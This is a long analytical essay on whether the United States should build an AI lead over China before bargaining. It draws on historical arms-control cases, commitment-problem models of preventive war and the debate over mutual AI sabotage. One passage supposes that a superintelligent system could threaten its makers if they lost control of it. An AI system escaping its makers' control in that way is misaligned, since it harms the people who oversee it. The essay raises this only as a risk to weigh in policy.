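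In 2025 Amodei doubted that China would cooperate but did not rule it out. China had shown little interest in American attempts to discuss AI safety, Amodei told ChinaTalk, and its record on climate commitments was mixed. A treaty might make AI 10% safer, which would still be worth having. Very strong evidence that AI threatened every country could improve the prospects for cooperation, and Amodei urged people who wanted a pause to look for such evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei still doubted this December that a joint halt would last, and preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

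The argument for a lead that depends least on Beijing is that it would protect the United States even if China refused to negotiate. A lead is much less help in reaching an agreement because of the commitment problem. The margin that protects the United States from Chinese cheating also leaves China with no protection from American cheating.

Seeking a lead may also make China refuse an agreement, which is the outcome the lead is meant to guard against. In September China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Stan's report, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while calling for restrictions that would widen the American lead. Ding argues that chips with built-in monitoring could one day help to verify an agreement, but that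 China is less likely to cooperate on them if Washington is using chips to hold it back. Ding allows that the chip controls may still be worthwhile, but asks Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

### How soon would a lead matter?

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says the opportunity to lock in a lead may not last long. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and compares AI to a basketball prospect who is always two years from being ready. This comparison overstates the delay, because Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and 2028 falls within that range.

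Ding argues mainly from history, having found that more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, spread slowly through economies. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding doubts that AI will spread much faster, citing a small OpenAI team that built software with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a lead in 2028 would provide little leverage, and China would have time to replace the chips it cannot buy.

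The history is less relevant if AI speeds up its own development, since laboratories could gain years of progress before the rest of the economy had adapted. One reader of Ding's newsletter complained that it barely considered this. Hacking is another exception, because software can spread faster than electric motors. After Mozilla began using Claude Mythos Preview, its Firefox team fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that the same work showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well defended. The evidence for a short window is therefore fairly good in hacking but weak for military power as a whole, where slow certification and training can delay the use of even a very good model.

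### Does racing defeat itself?

The arguments for moving fast may also be reasons not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind many calls to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

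A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, and that is when engineers would have the least time to develop ways to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, endangering the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Rivals could also anticipate this and try to stop the project by force.

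Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. Washington could hide its progress, but projects that need enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or Chinese leaders could believe that they might win, which requires a race too close to leave spare time for safety. So a lead large enough to give the United States leverage would also be large enough to alarm China.

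They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises with the payoff for racing alone. If the payoff were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to think there was at least an even chance that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

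Lead-first advocates have two good replies. One is that an American pause would not stop China. In an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves, developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster for the United States, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it instead. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. The disagreement is therefore about whether China would also stop, and whether Washington could verify that it had.

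The other reply is that a lead need not be decisive. Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. Chinese leaders would have less reason to start a war over a rival that was merely ahead. But advocates often describe a much larger advantage. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces, and Amodei's June essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. An advantage that large would give Washington enormous leverage, but it would also give Beijing good reason to prevent it. A smaller lead is safer to pursue but does less to worsen China's alternatives to a deal.

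### When would the leader make an offer?

Aschenbrenner comes closest to specifying the deal. Once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China and other adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner wanted the offer partly to prevent a last-minute attack on American AI projects. But a rival might see defeat coming and attack before Washington was certain enough of victory to make the offer. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist.

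In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but does not say what Washington should ask of Beijing or give in return. Chhabra told senators that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, and keep China behind in chips for as long as possible. If Washington never intends to sell the chips, it cannot trade them for Chinese concessions, though it could still offer access to American models or an end to other restrictions.

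In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting outsiders join the coalition if they meet its standards. One standard is rejecting repression that relies on AI, and Anthropic says China already uses AI to censor speech and control ethnic minorities. To join, China's leaders would have to change how they govern. They might well see that as a demand to give up power, even if the United States described it as a generous offer.

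By early December, Betz (2026) had reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier AI development if it was verifiable, global and included China. The United States and China could negotiate such a pause now, without waiting for a 12-month lead. According to The AI Daily Brief, Amodei was also among more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories who asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI.

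Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough to start bargaining from strength. Without such a number, an American president who was pulling ahead would usually have a reason to wait for better terms.

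## Has a clear lead made arms agreements easier to reach?

Waiting for a lead works as a bargaining strategy only if rivals sign agreements more readily once one of them is clearly ahead. Governments have not tested this with advanced AI, but they bargained over battleships, atomic bombs and missiles throughout the twentieth century, sometimes as near equals and sometimes with one side far ahead.

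A clear lead might make an agreement easier to reach by showing both sides who would win a conflict. Two overconfident rivals can together demand more than there is to share. The leader can also make concessions with less risk and has the strength to punish cheating.

A lead might instead hinder agreement, because the leader has less to gain from a deal and the weaker side would have to promise to stay behind. A state that expects to trail for decades anyway may as well accept the best terms on offer, but one that expects to catch up in four years has good reason to refuse.

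### Why arms agreements are rare

Neither idea explains why most rivals reach no agreement at all. Two states with 1,000 and 600 missiles could in principle agree to keep 100 and 60, which would save money without changing who is ahead. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a government determined to stay superior should prefer to do so for less money. Yet the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of its output.

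"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes the scarcity of arms agreements to the problem of monitoring. Each side needs to see enough of the other's territory to catch cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn which targets to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to expose cheating and low enough to keep the inspected state safe.

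In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being punished. Let τ be the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that fails, and S the extra value the deal creates, which the watcher can take away as punishment. Leaving out a discount for the future, cheating does not pay if

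[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose an attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of success, costs 1 unit and would gain the cheat 50, while the deal is worth 10. To deter cheating, the watcher has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If faster arming doubles the chance of success to 20%, the watcher has to detect about 88% of them.

The model also implies that the two states could always find an agreement if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however decisive the forbidden weapon and however slow the response to it. Perfect inspections would expose cheating immediately, so the other state would be no worse off than in an open race.

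Coe and Vaynman expect treaties without inspections where spies or satellites can see enough to verify compliance, treaties with inspections where inspectors would learn little else, and no treaty otherwise. They check this against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Monitoring problems came up in every setting, though they did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

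The gap in power was widest between the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors needed access to that office because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But access could have helped the United States, which was trying to have Saddam overthrown and whose CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The gap in power made monitoring harder for Iraq to accept, because the United States could act on whatever inspectors learned.

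### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States was building what would have been the world's most powerful battle fleet. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made cuts.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan's delegates could go down to 60%. Japan accepted 60%, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

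People who favour gaining a lead before bargaining can reasonably cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which Britain and Japan signed partly because they doubted they could afford to match the American shipbuilding programme. But the United States had not yet built its lead, and Congress might never have paid for it. Hughes was trading away an advantage that was only probable, and the other powers could not be sure the United States would ever gain it.

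The treaty also limited ships that could be tracked with the monitoring available. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and only intrusive inspections would have detected the switch. Britain refused such inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

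Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to political change in Germany and Japan. The ratio may have contributed to that change, since many Japanese naval officers resented it as a mark of permanent inferiority and turned against the colleagues who had accepted it. In this case a weaker state did agree to freeze its position, but the agreement lasted only about 14 years.

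### The atomic monopoly, 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the American and British bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic weapons before the bomb was ready. Bohr knew that the United States and Britain were ahead and wanted them to use their lead to open talks. He told Roosevelt that a permanent danger might outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great". *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes a warning he wrote in March 1945 that an offer made after a long delay could have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

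Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944. Their written agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Roosevelt did not show the agreement to any of his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president "had thought the matter only part way through".

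American officials also disagreed about how long the lead would last. Bush and his colleague James Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought it would take twenty, and he expected a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Policymakers who believed Groves had far less reason to hurry into talks than they would have had if they had expected a four-year lead.

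Nobody knows whether Bohr's approach would have worked. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so he could have checked an honest American message against their reports. But the message could also have alarmed him. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising research by the historian David Holloway, reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency about their own programme even on the eve of the first American test. An official American message might have convinced them sooner that it was urgent.

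The United States tried something close to a lead-first policy with nuclear weapons. In 1945 a committee of senior officials tentatively concluded that the country should keep its nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements with Moscow. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to use the nuclear monopoly to make the Soviets "more manageable", in the Department of Energy's paraphrase. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to Holloway's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima two weeks later as directed against the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb project then sped up.

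In July 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested considering how the American atomic monopoly might be used to change the Soviet political system. By September he had changed his mind. In a memorandum quoted in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), he warned Truman that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust.

In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would itself run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Bernard Baruch formally presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no great power could veto. Under this plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would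 first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls.

Each government proposed an order of steps that protected its own position. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while only the United States had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories.

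Better terms might not have produced an agreement on international control of atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, because the American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had mistrusted each other since early 1945. By their account, the American administration had given up hope of international control by mid-1946. Soviet motives are harder to establish because historians have much less Soviet evidence. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on newly available documents, shows that Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was still drafting proposals in October 1946 and linking the atomic talks to general disarmament.

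The nuclear monopoly made the United States willing to offer to give up a weapon that no other country had, which few states have proposed. But it would have done so only as the last step, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust a stronger rival to follow through.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1952

By 1952 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, but far fewer than the United States, and neither country had tested a full hydrogen bomb. In April the State Department set up a panel of advisers on disarmament, whose members included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA (*Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). Bush and several colleagues favoured postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test, due that November, and seeking an agreement that neither country would conduct one.

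The proposal avoided most of the problems that had caused Baruch's to fail. A large hydrogen explosion was hard to hide, so neither side would have needed inspectors on the other's territory. The United States could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union broke the agreement, and its larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, two hostile states could accept this sort of limit.

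The United States never made the offer. According to a State Department text printed with *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), in the official record of American diplomacy, the country already had an "unusually favorable position" towards the Soviet Union in disarmament diplomacy. The hydrogen bomb test went ahead on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election.

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's former secretary, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control over the hydrogen bomb. He pointed out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Sceptics can reply that Stalin might have refused, and that Soviet scientists were already working on their own design, which they tested in August 1953.

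The American test extended the US lead, but it may also have helped the Soviet programme catch up. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argue that its fallout could have revealed the essential trick of strongly compressing the hydrogen fuel before it ignited. British scientists learned this from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. Veterans of the Soviet programme have denied that they could analyse fallout well enough in 1952.

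### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The clearest success for unequal bargaining is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined.

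The strong states could offer things the others wanted, as the first hypothesis predicts. Inspectors visited mostly civilian plants, where they were unlikely to learn military secrets, and many of the countries giving up the bomb already had American or Soviet protection.

It is less clear that these benefits are why the treaty worked. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control as partly a way for Washington and Moscow to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman titled their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. On this view, the two superpowers agreed about who should not have the bomb, so weaker states had little room to play one off against the other.

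Even this treaty did little to restrain countries that had caught up or nearly had. France and China had already tested bombs, which the treaty would have let them keep, but they did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty's success with countries far behind the leaders is therefore weak evidence about how a country a few months behind would respond.

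### From a failed freeze to SALT I, 1964 to 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections to verify the freeze. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles, so the freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. The Soviet Union rejected both the unequal levels and the inspections. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because Soviet visitors might have learned about American warheads.

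Eight years later the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers. By then the Soviet Union had 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. The United States still had more warheads and bombers, so the two arsenals were roughly balanced.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. Their article's online appendix describes how Washington dropped its demand for inspections and how the negotiators switched from counting missiles, which satellites could not reliably see, to counting silos and submarines, which they could. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, before the freeze failed. Their coverage improved while the Soviet Union was catching up, so the two cases alone cannot show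 which change mattered more.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day in 1972, limited each side to two sites with 100 defensive missiles at each. The United States had a prospective lead in missile-defence technology, which worried Moscow, but the American programme had barely survived a Senate vote in 1969. The United States gave up an advantage it might not have been able to pay for, much as it had with battleships fifty years earlier.

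Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the ABM Treaty to argue that governments negotiate for several purposes at once: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. American negotiators wanted to restrain the Soviet missile build-up as well as to stabilise the nuclear balance. The prospect of an advantage can thus lead a government to negotiate, even when the resulting treaty leaves the two sides nearly equal.

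### Missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was ahead in one category of missile. Its new SS-20s could hit targets across western Europe from Soviet territory, and NATO had no equivalent on land. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary, which became known as the dual-track decision. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this type.

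Moscow declined to trade missiles it had for missiles that NATO had not yet built. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles of this range. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

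The Soviet Union accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981, and the main military change in between was the American missile deployment. Advocates of negotiating from strength can cite this, but the deployment matched a Soviet lead and did not create a clear American one. Pressure also cannot explain the timing on its own, because the Soviet Union first responded by walking out of the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was much more willing to make concessions than his predecessors.

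Coe and Vaynman emphasise inspections. The United States first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Officials mocked the idea as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty provided for much narrower inspections. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 were made in the same factory and had identical first stages, so American engineers built a scanner for the factory gate that measured each missile's second stage without opening its container.

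Soviet leaders also reconsidered how much inspections would harm them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, head of the General Staff, warned that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet forces in Europe were. Gorbachev's colleagues decided that this would embarrass the generals but would not weaken the country much.

### What the cases have in common

| Proposal | Balance at the time | Could each side check without inspectors? | Result |
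|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits, 1922 | United States able to outbuild the others | Yes | Treaty, lapsed in 1936 |
| Bohr's approach, 1944 | American and British lead, no bomb yet | No | Never offered |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | No | Failed |
| Hydrogen test standstill, 1952 | Large American lead in atomic bombs | Largely | Never offered |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Large American lead | Only in part | Failed |
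| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers, many states without the bomb | No, but civilian inspections were tolerable | Treaty, still in force |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Near parity overall | Yes | Treaties |
| Missiles in Europe, 1981–83 | Soviet lead in this category | No | Failed |
| Missiles in Europe, 1987 | Both sides had deployed | No, but narrow inspections sufficed | Treaty |

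No treaty in the table between major rivals was reached while one of them already had a large lead in the weapons being limited. The nearest exception is the 1922 treaty, in which Japan accepted an inferior ratio close to its existing strength. In 1922 and 1972, the possibility that the United States would build a lead seems to have helped. The United States could give up that possible lead by cancelling a programme, whereas in 1946 it would have had to hand over a monopoly it was already using.

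The two proposals that Washington never made cannot show that the Soviet Union would have refused, but they do show that the leading country chose not to ask. The 1952 case is the best evidence that a lead reduces interest in bargaining, because Washington did not pursue the idea even though monitoring would have been relatively easy. It is only one case, though, and an election was days away.

The difficulty of monitoring explains much of the rest. The Baruch Plan and the 1964 freeze proposal both faced a large gap in power and a need for intrusive inspections, and either problem could have caused them to fail. Nearly all these cases also involve the United States and the Soviet Union. The record is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that a clear lead makes rivals easier to deal with.

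NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, cites the strategist Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards* and doubts that hostile rivals will ever limit the capabilities they consider critical. On this view, near parity produced treaties only because neither side was giving up anything essential. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample because it abolished a whole class of modern missiles, though both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly argues that whether the adversaries want to negotiate at all is a more basic question than enforcement and comes before it.

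### How AI differs

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little, which helped make parity tolerable in 1972. They see no obvious point at which AI stops adding to a state's power. If there is none, two states at parity would still have a strong reason to cheat, and the good record of bargaining between equals might not extend to AI.

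Private companies develop most advanced AI, while governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. That could make inspections easier, because civilian sites usually hold fewer military secrets. But an AI laboratory's methods may be the secret most worth stealing, and someone who obtained a trained model's files could copy the whole system, unlike an inspector who visited a battleship. The Soviet Union usually feared inspections more than the United States did during the Cold War, but in AI the leader might have more to lose from them.

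The speed of AI development also makes monitoring harder. A battleship took years to build, which left time to detect it and respond. Laboratories release new models every few months, and outsiders may be unable to detect a better training method. SALT I's negotiators faced a similar problem and limited launchers, which satellites could count. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on large data centres. It would work less well if new methods let laboratories do more with the same chips, or if stolen models could run in small, unmonitored centres.

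America's position today is closer to its position in 1921 than in 1946. It is a few months ahead in models and has the chips to extend its lead, but it has no monopoly. Hughes could scrap half-built warships in public to prove that he was giving up a future lead. An American president who promised to leave chips idle would have to find another way to convince Beijing, because the chips could be training models again within days.

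## What can go wrong while one side is pulling ahead?

A decisive American lead might take several years to build, and for part of that time Chinese leaders could see it growing and still be able to act against it. Theories of war explain how a lead-first strategy could end in an attack during this period, even if neither government is aggressive or misjudges the other.

### Why states fight when both could do better

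War destroys things that both sides want, so a peaceful settlement could always leave both better off. Suppose two equally strong states are in dispute over a prize, and each would lose a tenth of the prize's value by going to war. Each expects to get 50% minus 10%, or 40%, by fighting, so both would gain from any split that gives each more than 40%. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would ever fail to reach such a deal, and found two convincing answers.

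One problem is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms, so talks may not reveal who would win. The other is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to go easy on its rival later.

Even when both sides agree exactly on how power is shifting, the commitment problem can lead the declining state to start a preventive war to stop its rival from growing stronger. Fearon explains that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia might never have invaded them, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to give way. A Russian promise of restraint would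 have been pointless because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

### When a declining state attacks

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. With simple arithmetic, we can turn Powell's general condition into a test for the United States and China.

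Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The United States is rising and China is declining, so the American chance of winning a fight will rise from p1 now to p2 from the next period on. The discount factor, d, is how much a government values the next period compared with this one. With d at 0.95, a prize of 1 next period is worth 0.95 now, and a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d), or 20, in total. A fight would settle the dispute for good, but in every period from then on the damage would cause China a loss equal to a share c of the prize, and the United States a loss equal to a share k.

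1. If China attacks now, it can expect (1 − p1 − c)/(1 − d).
2. If China waits, the most the United States can give it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From the next period, the United States could get (p2 − k)/(1 − d) by fighting, so China would not believe a promise to accept less. That leaves China at most (1 − p2 + k)/(1 − d), which it multiplies by d because it has to wait a period for it.

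China attacks if the first amount is larger than the other two combined. Multiplying everything by (1 − d) and cancelling gives

d × p2 − p1 > c + d × k.

The left side measures how much power is about to shift, and the right side measures what a fight would destroy. If the American chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in one period, the left side is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.355. If it rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, the left side is about 0.02, so even a small expected loss from fighting would be enough to prevent a fight.

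China can look further ahead than the next period, so a slow rise can still add up to a large one. If the American chance climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight equal steps, China would compare attacking now with eight periods of generous treatment followed by weakness. The left side is 0.95⁸ × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.10, and the American costs on the right side are also multiplied by 0.95⁸. The table shows what share of the prize each side would have to lose by fighting for China to hold back, assuming both lose the same share.

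| American chance of winning | Left side of the condition | Loss to each side that prevents an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% in one period | 0.355 | 18% |
| 50% to 90% over eight periods | 0.10 | 6% |
| 50% to 55% in one period | 0.02 | 1% |

A sudden gain is about three times as hard to make safe as a gradual gain of the same total size. This matters for AI because an intelligence explosion would leave the leader little time to compensate its rival.

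Slow change is also dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk comes from a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. A slower race eases the commitment problem but leaves more time for private information to lead to miscalculation.

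### What the rival expects the leader to do

The condition above assumes that the United States would later be as generous as anyone could believe, taking only what it could have won by fighting and leaving China the rest. In Fearon's original model, the stronger state instead demands as much as the weaker one will accept without fighting. With costs measured in the same way, China would then attack whenever d × p2 − p1 was greater than c × (1 − d). Even the drift from 50% to 55% would meet that condition unless a war cost China at least 45% of the prize. A rival that expects the leader to press every advantage may therefore attack to prevent even a small shift in power.

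Uncertainty, however, helps to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that China might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China as an independent state. Suppose China saw only a one-in-four chance that the American odds would jump to 90%, and otherwise expected no change. The left side of the condition would fall from 0.355 to 0.07. The same uncertainty makes an early bargain attractive, and both benefits fade as the winner becomes clear.

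The United States could try to reassure China, but Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial to a state that could dominate everyone else. American intentions could also change, because a new president might want something different or because power might make leaders more aggressive. They conclude that reassurance would be hard if a decisive American advantage were certain, but more feasible if it only had to make China somewhat less afraid.

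### Sabotage as a cheaper attack

A decisive strategic advantage would raise the American chance of winning to nearly 100%. If the two sides started from even odds and the United States lost almost nothing by using its advantage, the left side of the condition would be 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. China would then attack if it expected its losses from doing so to be worth less than 45% of the prize. Its losses would probably exceed that in a nuclear war, but might not if it wrecked a few data centres.

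In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project and, if the threat failed, carry it out, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, each side would hold back from a bid for dominance.

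Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that AI projects are easy to attack because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that most laboratories have weak security and that states could block their chip supply for months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. MAIM also has the more modest aim of holding off a race for some years while states work out something more stable. In the model, p1 becomes the chance that the American project survives sabotage, and China is tempted to strike while that chance is still low.

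### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Unlike a nuclear launch, progress in AI has no obvious moment when rivals would clearly have to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, from April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney describe how a state could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Rivals might also miss the steps, since a developer could hide its data centres or spread training across many sites. Even if they found the project, they might misjudge how dangerous it was.

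Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help is one fairly clear red line. They think getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, so a rival would have time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would count, and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

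The argument about ambiguity is good, but the one about timing depends on whether its forecast is right. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, notes that others expect automated research to move too fast for anyone to respond. It also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would mean deterring advanced AI altogether, not just the last stage of a race.

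Wildeford and Delaney also think that AI-enabled attacks could be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can stop a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. That is true, but they also expect a rival's first, limited attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. An American laboratory that cannot tell Chinese sabotage from Russian sabotage, or from an accident, will not know whose line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with.

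Sabotage might also do too little damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A MIRI author reports that American and Chinese teams in war games often slow each other's AI projects through sabotage, but had not seen a game in which this stopped development. A delay might not deter a determined state if victory would mean dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can still push a state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

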